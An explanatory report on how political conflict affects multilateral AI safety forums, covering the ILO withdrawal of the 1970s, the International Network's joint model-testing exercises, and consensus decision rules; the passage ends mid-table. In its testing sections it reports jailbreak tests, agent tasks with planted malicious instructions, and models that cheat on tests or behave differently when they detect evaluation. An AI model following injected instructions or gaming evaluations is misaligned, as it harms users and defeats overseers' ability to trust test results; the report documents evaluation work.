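# Consensus rules, secretariats and the protection of technical work in multilateral AI safety forums

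## What are multilateral AI safety forums, and how does political conflict reach their technical work?

A multilateral AI safety forum is a recurring meeting at which several governments discuss the risks of advanced AI systems. At some forums, government scientists also do technical work: they design and run tests of AI systems, argue over what the results mean, and publish them. These structured tests, called evaluations, measure what a system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Many of the governments involved are in conflict with one another over export controls, territory or human rights, and their delegates bring those conflicts to the meetings.

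The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) is the forum most focused on testing. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are government testing institutes, which hold joint exercises where several institutes test the same AI system to compare methods and results. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, trace the Network back to the meeting that the British government convened at Bletchley Park in 2023. That meeting was also the first in a series of AI summits with different hosts, including the Paris summit of February 2025.

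*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer bodies at the United Nations. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought together all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts, writes the annual report that informs the Dialogue. The United States and China also hold bilateral talks on AI, and Kerry and colleagues judged that cooperation tentative and narrow as of early 2025.

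Nobody has organized these forums into a system, and China is adding another. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement to set up its World AI Cooperation Organization, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and only narrow common ground in forums with wider membership. This is a problem for anyone who wants American and Chinese scientists to compare test results, because a forum that includes both countries starts with less to agree on.

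### Procedure, and three ways of using it as a shield

A forum's mandate is the text that sets what it may do and for how long. Duration can matter as much as content. The UN General Assembly gave the scientific panel three years, but as of summer 2026 it had authorised only one more session of the Dialogue that is supposed to use the panel's reports. The chair presides, gives speakers the floor and announces what the meeting has decided. The secretariat is the permanent staff that prepares meetings, papers and records. An observer attends and can usually speak, but takes no part in decisions. Most formal meetings open with members adopting the agenda, the list of subjects to be discussed. This step comes before any scientific discussion and is the first opportunity for a delegation to get its dispute discussed or to try to stop the meeting.

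Three procedural devices might protect technical work from such a delegation. One is consensus, under which a decision passes without a vote if no member formally objects. Consensus is less strict than unanimity, which requires every member to vote in favour, so a single abstention defeats a proposal. It is stricter than rough consensus, under which a chair declares agreement once participants have answered the objections, even if some members still object. Consensus could protect technical work because no coalition can outvote a member and condemn that member in the forum's name, but it also lets any member hold up a technical finding.

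Agenda control is the power to decide what a forum discusses, in what order, and on the basis of whose draft. A forum can leave that power with its secretariat, on the theory that career staff have less reason than delegations to put a territorial dispute on the programme of a testing workshop. Separate political time gives such disputes their own scheduled session, agenda item or consultation, so that other sessions can proceed. Delegates who know they will be able to raise a dispute later may feel less need to raise it during technical work.

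### Mitrany's functionalism and the quarrel of the 1970s

All of this assumes that people can keep technical cooperation apart from politics, at least during a meeting. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist who worked in Britain, gave the classic statement of that assumption in *A Working Peace System* (1943). His theory, functionalism, holds that states share practical problems none of them can solve alone, so they should build an agency for each problem and limit it to that problem. In the reasoning that Tajgman (1981) sets out in *Political Resolutions in the International Labor Organization*, states agree in advance on the agency's purpose, and their commitment to that purpose keeps conflict inside it small, though delegates will still argue over particular programmes. *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998), an appreciation of his life and work, credits him with influencing the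 drafters of the UN Charter, above all in their plans for the specialized agencies. These are autonomous UN bodies that each work in a technical field, such as the World Health Organization (WHO).

Critics have found this too trusting. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?* ("What is left of international functionalism?") faults Mitrany for treating states as overly rational and so suggesting that experts can resolve political conflicts by debating them. *International functionalism and democracy* separates two of his ideas. The first is that institutions work best when their form and powers follow their function. The second is "technical self-determination", the idea that the task itself would determine experts' policies and nobody would contest them. Several critics call this second idea naive and antidemocratic, and the article treats it as optional for functionalists.

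The three devices make sense if states are expected to contest experts' findings, since otherwise a forum would have nothing to protect those findings from. Consensus rules and guarded agendas are for people who expect such disputes but still want a separate place to produce the findings.

By the mid-1970s American officials thought the specialized agencies were no longer such places, and they called the problem "politicization". The sharpest fight was over the International Labour Organization (ILO), which dates from 1919 and sets international labour standards. Each country sends a tripartite delegation of two government delegates, one worker delegate and one employer delegate, who each vote separately. The United States had joined in 1934 and paid a quarter of the budget.

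Beigbeder (1979), in *The United States' Withdrawal from the International Labor Organization*, gives the fullest account of the break. In 1970 the ILO's new Director-General appointed a Soviet citizen as one of his deputies, and the US Congress held back dues in protest. In June 1974 the ILO's annual conference condemned Israel for racial discrimination and violations of trade union rights, by 224 votes to none with 122 abstentions, before any expert body had looked into the charges. A year later it admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) as an observer, and the American delegation walked out. On 6 November 1975 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger gave the two years' notice that the ILO constitution requires. (Carter (1977), in *International Labor Organization Statement by the President*, dated the letter a day earlier.)

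Kissinger's letter complained that governments controlled the workers' and employers' delegates from many countries, and that the ILO applied its human rights standards selectively. It also complained that the ILO condemned states without using its own fact-finding procedures and spent its time on relations between states, which was a matter for other parts of the UN. The United States then backed a rule to screen out political resolutions that had nothing to do with the ILO's work or that bypassed its procedures. In June 1977 the conference voted 134 to 2 for the rule, but it failed because the 219 abstentions did not count towards the quorum. President Carter ended American membership that November because, he said in *International Labor Organization Statement on the Termination of U.S. Membership* (1977), the ILO had not taken corrective measures.

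The stated reasons do not explain well why the United States left the ILO when it did. Beigbeder points out that the ILO had been seating workers' delegates from countries without free unions since 1927, and that Washington had tolerated this. The United States also stayed in WHO and in UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, though both had also condemned Israel. The difference at the ILO was the influence of the American trade union federation, the AFL-CIO, and its president, George Meany. Seidman (1975), in *Future Relations with the International Labor Organization (ILO)*, forwarded to President Ford a memorandum in which the Secretary of Labor, John Dunlop, warned that the AFL-CIO would not support paying further dues until the government gave notice of withdrawal. Kissinger, who by Beigbeder's account was personally against leaving, told the UN Secretary-General that "Meany is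 up in arms", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975).

It is unclear whether "politicization" means anything more than losing votes. Tajgman, following Lyons, Baldwin and McNemar, defines it as members' use of an organisation's procedures for purposes outside its specialised competence. But ILO members disagreed about what the organisation's competence covered. Western states read it narrowly, while Eastern European and developing states read it broadly, and complaints of politicization grew louder as the West lost its majority. Western workers' delegates had also sponsored condemnations of Spain in 1969, South Africa in 1971 and, in a text merged with an Eastern European draft, Chile in 1974. *Labor and hegemony* goes further and treats the American notice of withdrawal as an exercise of hegemonic power.

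That reading explains the timing, and perhaps much of the indignation, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about procedure. A body should not reach its verdict before its experts report, whoever holds the majority. The conference did so in 1974, when it condemned Israel before sending a mission to investigate. Tajgman says the mission's report was generally favourable to Israeli policies.

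How much this political conflict harmed technical work is less clear than the volume of complaints suggests. The CIA's *Politicization of International Technical Organizations* (1975) found a lot of political rhetoric but only minor damage to the agencies' work. It judged that developing countries often did not want to disrupt bodies they expected to benefit from, or lacked the expertise to do so. The State Department's historians have published only the introduction and key judgments, without the measurements behind these findings. The study also predates the worst of the ILO dispute.

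Tajgman has firmer evidence of disruption, though the disruption was limited. In 1973 a single draft resolution against Israel took up so much time that the ILO's conference adopted no resolutions, and in 1975 a fight over Chile crowded out every other resolution. Yet in 1972 delegates condemned Portugal and still passed four resolutions on ordinary ILO business. The quarrels displaced other resolutions, but not the ILO's labour conventions or its roughly 600 cooperation programmes, which did not go through that procedure.

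American delegates had complained that politics was diverting the ILO from its substantive work, but the American withdrawal left less money for that work. Beigbeder puts the loss at $42.3 million, a quarter of the two-year budget of $169 million. The ILO abolished 110 posts, discontinued its well-regarded *Legislative Series* and cut back its regional services.

Carter (1980) took the United States back into the International Labour Organization on 13 February 1980 and said, in *International Labor Organization Statement on the U.S. Decision To Rejoin the Organization*, that a majority of members had reduced its politicization since the country left. There was some evidence for this, as another resolution against Israel had failed in 1978 for lack of a quorum. But four months after Carter's statement, the conference adopted a resolution against Israel over its settlements, in milder language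 than its sponsors had proposed.

### Five routes from the conflict to the work

Political conflict can affect who is admitted to a technical body, what is on its agenda, how its findings are worded, who attends, and what its experts can examine. The older agencies have examples of most of these.

Disputes over admission are about who gets a seat and under what name. The Office of the Historian's *Issues of Representation in International Organizations* lists State Department telegrams from 1976 on two of them. One was over whether the Socialist Republic of Vietnam should take the seats that the defeated Republic of Vietnam had held in various international organisations, and the other was over whether the PLO could sit as an observer at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither concerned the organisations' technical subjects.

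Political conflict can push outside subjects onto a forum's agenda, which is the danger people usually have in mind, but it can also keep relevant subjects off. In 1980 the ILO committee that handled resolutions spent nine of its fourteen days on Israeli settlements. Since 1939 the Director-General had been able to withhold a resolution if the officers of the governing body agreed unanimously, but Tajgman found that they had never used this rule. Before the Geneva meeting, Komaitis (2026) warned governments in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* against leaving out security because it exposes their competing interests. He argued that the most consequential conversations would then take place elsewhere.

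Political conflict can also affect technical work less visibly, through the wording of findings. In 1976 WHO's assembly declined to examine a report by three medical experts on health in the Israeli-occupied territories. The official reason was that Israel had invited the experts as individuals, so the report was not their committee's. Beigbeder cites other sources that attribute the refusal to the report's mention of improvements since 1967. Some bodies have a formal government approval step, where states accept, amend or block a text that experts have written, and states can apply the same pressure there line by line.

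Political conflict can also affect attendance, meaning which individuals may come once their state has a seat. Delegates at the ILO repeatedly challenged the credentials of workers' representatives from countries with a single official union, such as the Soviet Union, but the conference repeatedly let them stay. In a testing forum the problem is more practical, because without the engineers who ran an evaluation, the people present cannot say much about why two institutes got different results.

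Access to models and data matters more to AI forums than to most of their predecessors, because private companies own the systems under test and governments can restrict who uses them. Komaitis reports that in 2026 a US export control directive, prompted by fears about cybersecurity, forced the developer Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models offline worldwide. Even without such a directive, access depends on national arrangements. Tanner and colleagues report that the American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has evaluation agreements with five developers. Those agreements do not by themselves give another country's institute any rights.

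### Four tests of insulation

Insulation is the degree to which technical work continues, and its results stay unaltered, while members are in political conflict. Since the ILO's members never settled which subjects counted as political, it is more useful to look at what happens to the work. We can check whether meetings still take place, whether the institutes still run tests, whether they publish the results unaltered, and whether rival states still take part.

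A forum can meet one of these criteria by failing another. Rival states will find it easy to stay if nobody publishes anything that embarrasses them. Results are safest from tampering when all the members are already allies, but such a forum has given up on including rivals from the start. A forum may also keep meeting for years after its members have stopped testing anything, so regular meetings alone are weak evidence of success.

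The ILO of the late 1970s ran no evaluations, but the tests fit it well enough if its research and field programmes are counted instead. The annual conference met throughout, and the programmes continued with less money. Its record on unaltered results is poor. In June 1977 the conference failed to adopt its own committee's report on which states were breaking ILO standards, with 137 votes in favour, none against and 197 abstentions. The report had named the Soviet Union, Argentina and Ethiopia, among others, and had set aside Arab accusations against Israel after reading Israel's written reply. Of the rival states, the Soviet Union stayed, while the United States was absent for a little over two years.

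## How do governments test AI models together?

The four tests of insulation apply better to the Network than to the ILO, because the Network's members run evaluations together and publish results. The members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, launched the international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Germany and Italy had signed its founding text, the Seoul Statement, but the United States later named Kenya as the last member rather than either of them, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The more established institutes then had 20 to 30 staff each, and most budgets were around $10 million a year, though Britain's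 was about $65 million. Australia and Kenya had not yet said whether they would set up an institute.

The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US AI Safety Institute as chair. As Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, they signed a mission statement that committed them to work together on research, best practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting test results, and bringing more countries into the field. They have since met in Vancouver (July 2025), San Diego (December 2025) and Seoul (July 2026), among other places. In San Diego they adopted the present name and made the UK "Network Coordinator", a light form of secretariat.

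The Network began without a formal way to make decisions. CSIS found that the Seoul Statement did not address leadership or voting, which left members to rely on consensus or on projects that each could opt into. CSIS suggested giving more say to members that contribute more. The members have since named a coordinator, but their announcements of the Network's new name and later texts describe no rule for decisions. The joint exercises have mostly been opt-in, with a few institutes running the tests and others joining where they have the staff or language skills.

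### The pilot on Llama 3.1 405B

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight language model whose developer, Meta, published the trained parameters for others to download and run. The institutes used three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes unanswerable questions to catch a model inventing answers. MMMLU tests a model across fourteen languages. The members acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to reveal much about a strong model, but they mainly wanted to learn how several teams could run the same test.

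The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that three teams' first GSM8K scores for the same model differed by more than five percentage points. All three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how long a response it allowed. A model that reaches the length limit before giving its answer gets no credit. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after the debugging.

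| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers (%) | SQuAD2.0, F1 score (%) | Prompts used for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The SQuAD2.0 scores differed because the teams had deliberately written different prompts. The Americans, who spent extra time tuning theirs, scored 9.4 F1 points above the British. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and gives partial credit to answers that overlap with the correct one.) Both scores are valid, but they reflect different conditions, since the British used ordinary instructions and the Americans tried to get the best performance from the model. Two rival governments could publish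 such scores in good faith and then argue over which was right. To address this, the members reported the spread of scores across prompting strategies and documented their choices. They also discussed preregistration, in which teams fix their methods before they see any results.

In the American institute's run of MMMLU, the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute gave the model worked reasoning only in English, so some of that gap may have come from the test.

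### Ten languages, and a model as judge

The members presented their second exercise at the Paris summit in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led the work on languages, using two open-weight models: Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 (27B). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used the prompts to test whether the models would help with violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy breaches or intellectual property violations, and whether jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards) would succeed.

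Singapore ran the tests in every language, while Australia and Japan repeated them in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Another language model then graded the responses, and people from the institutes graded them again.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. They were weakest against jailbreaks, to which at least one of the models responded acceptably only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, safeguards were weaker in English than in other languages.

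The automated judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu and 10.6% of Mandarin. In the most common type of disagreement, the model gave a warning and then supplied harmful content anyway, and the judge failed to flag it. This is useful to know for anyone who wants to automate the grading. The differences between languages are less certain, because each language was tested only once, the translations varied in quality, there were few human graders, and the pilot had already shown that prompting alone could move a score by nine points.

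Even careful graders need to know whose laws and customs to apply. The Canadian institute translated its prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong, but judged the responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts written to test malicious use no longer worked as tests. This was a minor issue of method among ten friendly governments. If the members disagreed about what speech or conduct should be legal, they could dispute a large share of the prompts.

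Britain led a separate strand on hacking. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and on 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits the United States, among others, with input and analysis. The members found that agreeing on software and prompts beforehand spared them much of the reconciling they had done in November. They reported 800 samples for Cybench and 130,000 for the French benchmark, but no scores.

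### Testing agents

In the third exercise, the members tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a course of action and carry it out using tools such as email or a web browser. They published the results to accompany their Vancouver meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page that contained a planted malicious instruction. Others used requests so vague that an agent could expose private data by carrying them out carelessly. All the tools were simulated, so no real money moved if an agent agreed to send stolen funds.

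*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. These are much lower than the rates in the language exercise, but the two are hard to compare because an agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing a harmless task or, in some cases, by being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. Some agents also appeared to notice that they were in a simulation. One completed a task involving a fake identity and then advised the user to run such simulations responsibly.

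The two automated judges did worse here than on plain conversation. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran a strand of hacking tests on two other models to find out which settings change a score. They used Cybench again and an easier set of 79 tasks called Intercode. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Most of the other settings they varied had little effect, which was perhaps surprising after the pilot. Removing a single tool or rewording the agent's instructions made no significant difference, and doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) produced almost no extra successes.

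Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, hurt one model and had little effect on the other. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as Model E, but UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a short account of the same work, attributes the decline to Model F. The discrepancy looks like a simple slip, but readers cannot check by testing the models because the members have not named them.

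The list of participants in the agent exercise has nine names and does not include the United States, although Japan AISI's notice gives the number of countries as ten. The hacking strand did use a version of Cybench that the US institute had built. The nine participants did not explain the US absence from the list. The exercise still went ahead, which would not have been possible under a rule requiring every member to take part.

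### What the San Diego and Seoul texts settle

Since the agent exercise the members' main joint publications have been guidance on method. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the results of the San Diego meeting, which the members published in February 2026. It lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before running it
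- document their methods so that others can repeat the work
- match the effort they put into drawing out a model's abilities to the purpose of the test
- check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- give estimates of uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
- take account of different languages and cultures

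Several of these are lessons from the joint exercises, and governments seem unlikely to object to any of them. The harder matters are in a list of five open questions. The members had not settled whether an evaluation needs a risk model, which explains how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. They also left open what evaluators should do first when resources are short, how much they should disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems instead of the models inside them.

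The published accounts reveal little about how the members reached agreement. UK AISI reports that "attendees" could not agree on templates, but the attendees included people from industry as well as the ten members, so it is unclear whose objection counted. "Consensus" in this text means a shared scientific opinion, and UK AISI does not say whether one government could have struck out a sentence. The members could list their disagreements as open questions and publish the rest without resolving them.

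The American account is more explicit about whose draft mattered. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the result a "preliminary consensus" that reflects much of the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. It singles out CAISI's draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, which the members' next text also builds on.

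The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, its first full best-practice document, for the Seoul meeting of July 2026. It is a manual for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. The San Diego text calls for suitable effort in drawing out a model's abilities, and the manual explains how evaluators can do this without misleading themselves. Evaluators should divide the questions into three sets: two to five items for initial experiments, about 70 to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and about 20 to 30% for the final score. They should not look at the final set while tuning, since a team that adjusts its prompts to the questions it reports on will overstate what the model can do.

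The manual also tells evaluators to keep full logs, check automated judges against human grades, and start with small runs. Its section on debugging covers models that cheat, for instance by searching for answers online, models that behave differently when they detect a test, and providers that serve a degraded version of a model.

It does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, or propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also does not cover how to interpret results, although the members had promised in 2024 to develop shared approaches to this.

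Individual institutes have published their own papers on some of the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists a Singaporean paper on testing whole systems, a French paper on priorities, and a Canadian paper that argues for openness about methods while withholding dangerous material, such as data on chemical or biological hazards. Publishing separately lets a member take a position without asking the other nine to endorse it.

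### Where a government could object

Political objections could first arise over the choice of model. The members avoided much of this problem in the pilot and the language exercise by testing open-weight models, which required no special access. A government may still dislike seeing a company from its own country do worse than another. In the language exercise, the members named a French model and an American one but did not disclose which had scored 73.7%. An outsider could probably find out by running the same public prompts on both. In the agent exercise, the members did not name the models at all. Anonymity gives governments less to object to, but it is hard to reconcile with the members' later agreement that others should be able to repeat an evaluation.

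The choice of risks has also been cautious. The exercises so far have covered school mathematics, reading, ordinary crime, privacy, fraud and hacking puzzles, mostly using public benchmarks. None dealt with biological or nuclear weapons. Jackson reports that at the San Francisco meeting the United States set up a separate task force of its own agencies to test models for such dangers. CSIS had expected that legal limits might prevent institutes from sharing sensitive information about models. Governments may have kept the most contentious tests at home without anyone having to object in the Network.

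An objection to sharing results would do the most scientific damage, at least if it covered the raw logs. Singapore's 89.9% on GSM8K looked like a finding about Llama, and the teams discovered that it was an artefact of the settings only by comparing code and transcripts. If one team had been forbidden to share its logs, the three governments would have had different numbers and no way to explain them.

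Publication is the last point at which a government could intervene, by asking for softer wording, delaying the report or withdrawing its name. The members have reduced the stakes by describing their results as secondary to the lessons about method. In Paris they added that nobody should read the scores as evidence that a model was unsafe or fit for release. The exercise reports record no political objection at any of these steps, but the participants wrote them and had little reason to mention one.

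### The dropped word "safety"

The removal of "safety" from the network's name raises the suspicion that safety has become a lower priority. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, cited a draft document saying that the change reflected a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and mostly discusses trust and adoption. Later texts give the suspicion some support. In 2024 the members agreed on principles for assessing risk and promised to work on interpreting test results. By 2026 they were unsure whether an evaluation needs a risk model, and their manual did not cover interpretation.

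The joint work had modest aims from the start. A year before the Network changed its name, the members wrote in their report on the pilot that they were not aiming at "producing novel or safety-oriented results". The language and agent exercises did test safeguards, but the members described those results as secondary too. The hacking strands measured ability, much as the manual does. The members have not disowned the earlier exercises. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the language exercise as the work of the renamed Network.

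The new name may instead have kept the technical work acceptable to every member, above all the United States. The timing is consistent with this, since the British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names. The United States was missing from the list of participants in July 2025, but it hosted the San Diego meeting in December and was claiming credit for the consensus in February. All ten members are still in the network. NIST says CAISI takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". An agency with those instructions can defend a network for measurement science more easily at home than one for AI safety. None of the governments has given this as the reason for the change, so this remains an inference.

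The second reading explains the name better, though the written guidance did become narrower. Keeping the United States in the Network may have justified that, since the US institute supplied both a hacking benchmark and the draft the guidance is based on. The members plan to write about agents next, where questions of harm will be harder to leave out. In the agent exercise, graders had to decide whether a request was malicious before they could mark the task, and they did not always agree.

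## What does a consensus rule do to technical findings?

The Network's ten members have managed without a written decision rule, which is easier when most of them are allies and taking part in tests is voluntary. A forum that included both the United States and China would probably need a written rule, and its founders would probably choose some form of consensus. Diplomats use "consensus" loosely for several rules, which differ in how much power they give one government over a finding it dislikes.

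| Rule | A proposal passes if | What one dissatisfied member can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member votes for it | Stop it by voting no or by abstaining | Amendments to the EU treaties, which every member state must ratify |
| Consensus | No member present formally objects | Stop it by objecting, but not by abstaining | The World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| Silence procedure | No member objects before a deadline | Stop it by objecting in time | The UN General Assembly during the pandemic in 2020, with at least 72 hours to object |
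| Consensus minus one | No member objects, leaving aside the state that the decision concerns | Stop it, unless it is the state concerned | The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which suspended Yugoslavia this way in 1992 |
| Rough consensus | The chair judges that participants have answered the objections, even if some still object | Argue against it, but not stop it alone | The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards |

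The difference between unanimity and consensus matters most to a government that dislikes a text only mildly. Under consensus, it can stay silent or miss the meeting, and later tell its parliament that it never voted for the text. Official labels do not always reflect this difference. The Council of the EU takes some decisions by "unanimity", but an abstention there does not block a proposal, so in practice the rule is closer to consensus. Theorists also tend to use "unanimity" for any rule that lets one opponent block a proposal, so most of their results apply to consensus as well.

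A silence procedure reduces the need for meetings, but small institutes may not be able to read a technical report within 72 hours. Consensus minus one looks promising for AI evaluations because it prevents a single government from blocking a finding, and the government most likely to object is the one whose company built the model, though it could still block the finding if one other government also objected.

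### Why rivals might want a veto

The political argument for consensus is that a government risks little by joining a forum that cannot outvote it. Under consensus, either Israel or the United States could on its own have blocked the ILO's 1974 resolution, and the United States would have had one less grievance against the organization.

Maggi and Morelli (2003) argue in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* that no outside authority can make a sovereign state carry out a decision it voted against, so the state will comply only if it expects to gain more from future cooperation than from defecting now.

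Suppose three governments repeatedly decide on joint projects that work only if all three take part. Each government is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1 from each project, independently of the others. If all three must agree, the average decision is worth 1/8 to each government. If any two can commit the third, it is worth 1/4, because the group also goes ahead with projects that benefit two governments and hurt the third. So before they know which projects will come up, all three should prefer majority rule.

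A government that loses a vote can save 1 by staying out, but if the others then stop cooperating for good, it forgoes an average of 1/4 on every later decision. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a government gives to the next decision relative to the present one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under Maggi and Morelli's condition, majority decisions hold only if the saving from defecting is no larger than δ/(1 − δ) times the average value of a decision. With these values, 1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 1/4, or δ ≥ 0.8. If δ is lower, unanimity is the best rule available because it never requires a government to act against its own interest.

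In this model, δ also falls when governments are unstable or when the forum rarely decides anything. If an AI forum meets once or twice a year and its delegations change after elections, its δ could easily be below the threshold.

The same model gives much weaker support to a veto over technical findings. Maggi and Morelli show that majority rule is easier to sustain when members' preferences are similar. If the three governments in the example nearly always agreed, the threshold would fall from 0.8 towards two-thirds. This is an argument for majority rule among allies and a veto among rivals. But they also find that, for middling values of δ, an organisation that handles both sensitive and technical issues does best with unanimity on the sensitive ones and majority rule on the technical ones, which is roughly what the EU does.

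The argument about enforcement applies to decisions that need everyone's cooperation to have any effect, as an agreement to use one reporting format might. It doesn't apply to findings, because a finding such as Llama's score on a mathematics test can be true without any government's compliance. American and Chinese officials can also usually guess which side of a dispute they will be on, so they choose rules with some idea of whom those rules will favor.

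### The price of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared two costs of a decision rule. The external cost is what a member expects to bear when others decide against its interests. It falls as the rule requires more members to agree, and reaches zero when everyone must. The decision-making cost is the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision. It rises with the number who must agree, most steeply near unanimity, because the last few members know that nothing can pass without them and can demand concessions in return for their consent. The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs, so it usually falls short of unanimity unless being outvoted would be very harmful.

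For a testing forum, the external cost is mostly embarrassment, commercial harm to a national company, or the exposure of secrets. These can be serious, but the decision cost is also unusually high because AI models go out of date quickly. A report that takes a year to clear may describe a system that its developer has already replaced.

Governments can also hold out on purpose. They often announce before a meeting what they will refuse to accept, which makes it awkward to back down. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models negotiators who can announce in advance that they will reject any offer below some threshold, where each announcement binds only with a certain probability. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which this wastes value. Efficient equilibria exist only if announcements are likely enough to bind and the group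 is small enough. A plausible explanation for the first condition is that negotiators are reluctant to make a threat they can't withdraw, because it is so likely to end in deadlock.

A formal veto is also more useful to some members than to others. In *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, Steinberg (2002) studied the WTO and its predecessor, the GATT, where every member has the same right to object. He found that when members launched rounds of trade negotiations, they bargained within the rules and reached roughly symmetrical outcomes. Powerful states used leverage from outside the rules when the rounds closed and members made binding law. The European Community and the United States dominated the agenda. Steinberg calls this "organized hypocrisy" because members maintain the principle that states are equal while the outcomes reflect their unequal power. He explains that powerful states accept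 the consensus rule because bargaining under it reveals what other states want, which helps them set the agenda.

*Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) argues that WTO members are not all equally able to maintain a veto. A small state that depends on a larger one for trade or aid may soon have to drop its objection. The article proposes that members still seek consensus, but with a "visible shadow of a vote", since the WTO's founding agreement allows votes. An objector would then know that the others could eventually outvote it.

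Steinberg's finding makes it hard to interpret an apparently harmonious technical forum. The Network's first agreed guidance drew heavily on American drafts, as the US institute itself pointed out. The Americans may have used the kind of quiet power Steinberg describes, or they may simply have had the best draft. The guidance doesn't show which, and under consensus both would look the same from outside.

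### How often would someone object?

Under a consensus rule, a single objection blocks a proposal. If each of n members objects with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that a proposal is blocked is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 5%, a forum of 10 members loses about 40% of its proposals and a forum of 40 loses about 87%. In a forum of 193, the size of the UN's Global Dialogue, a p of only 1% blocks about 86%. A forum of 10 would pass 90% of its proposals only if each member objected to no more than about one in 95. In a forum of 40, the limit would be about one in 380.

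Longer texts are more likely to lose points under a consensus rule, because a government can object to any part of them. If each of n members independently objects to each of k points with probability p, the chance that every point survives is (1 − p)^(nk). The San Diego guidance contains eight points of agreement. If each of the ten members had a 1% chance of objecting to each point, the chance of losing at least one would have been 55%.

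The formula is useful mainly for showing how much its result depends on the assumption that members object independently. But governments object for shared reasons, since allies coordinate and some subjects annoy nearly everyone. The table keeps each member's average rate of objection at 5% and changes only how the objections overlap.

| Pattern of objections | Blocked, 10 members | Blocked, 40 members |
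|---|---|---|
| Members always object together | 5% | 5% |
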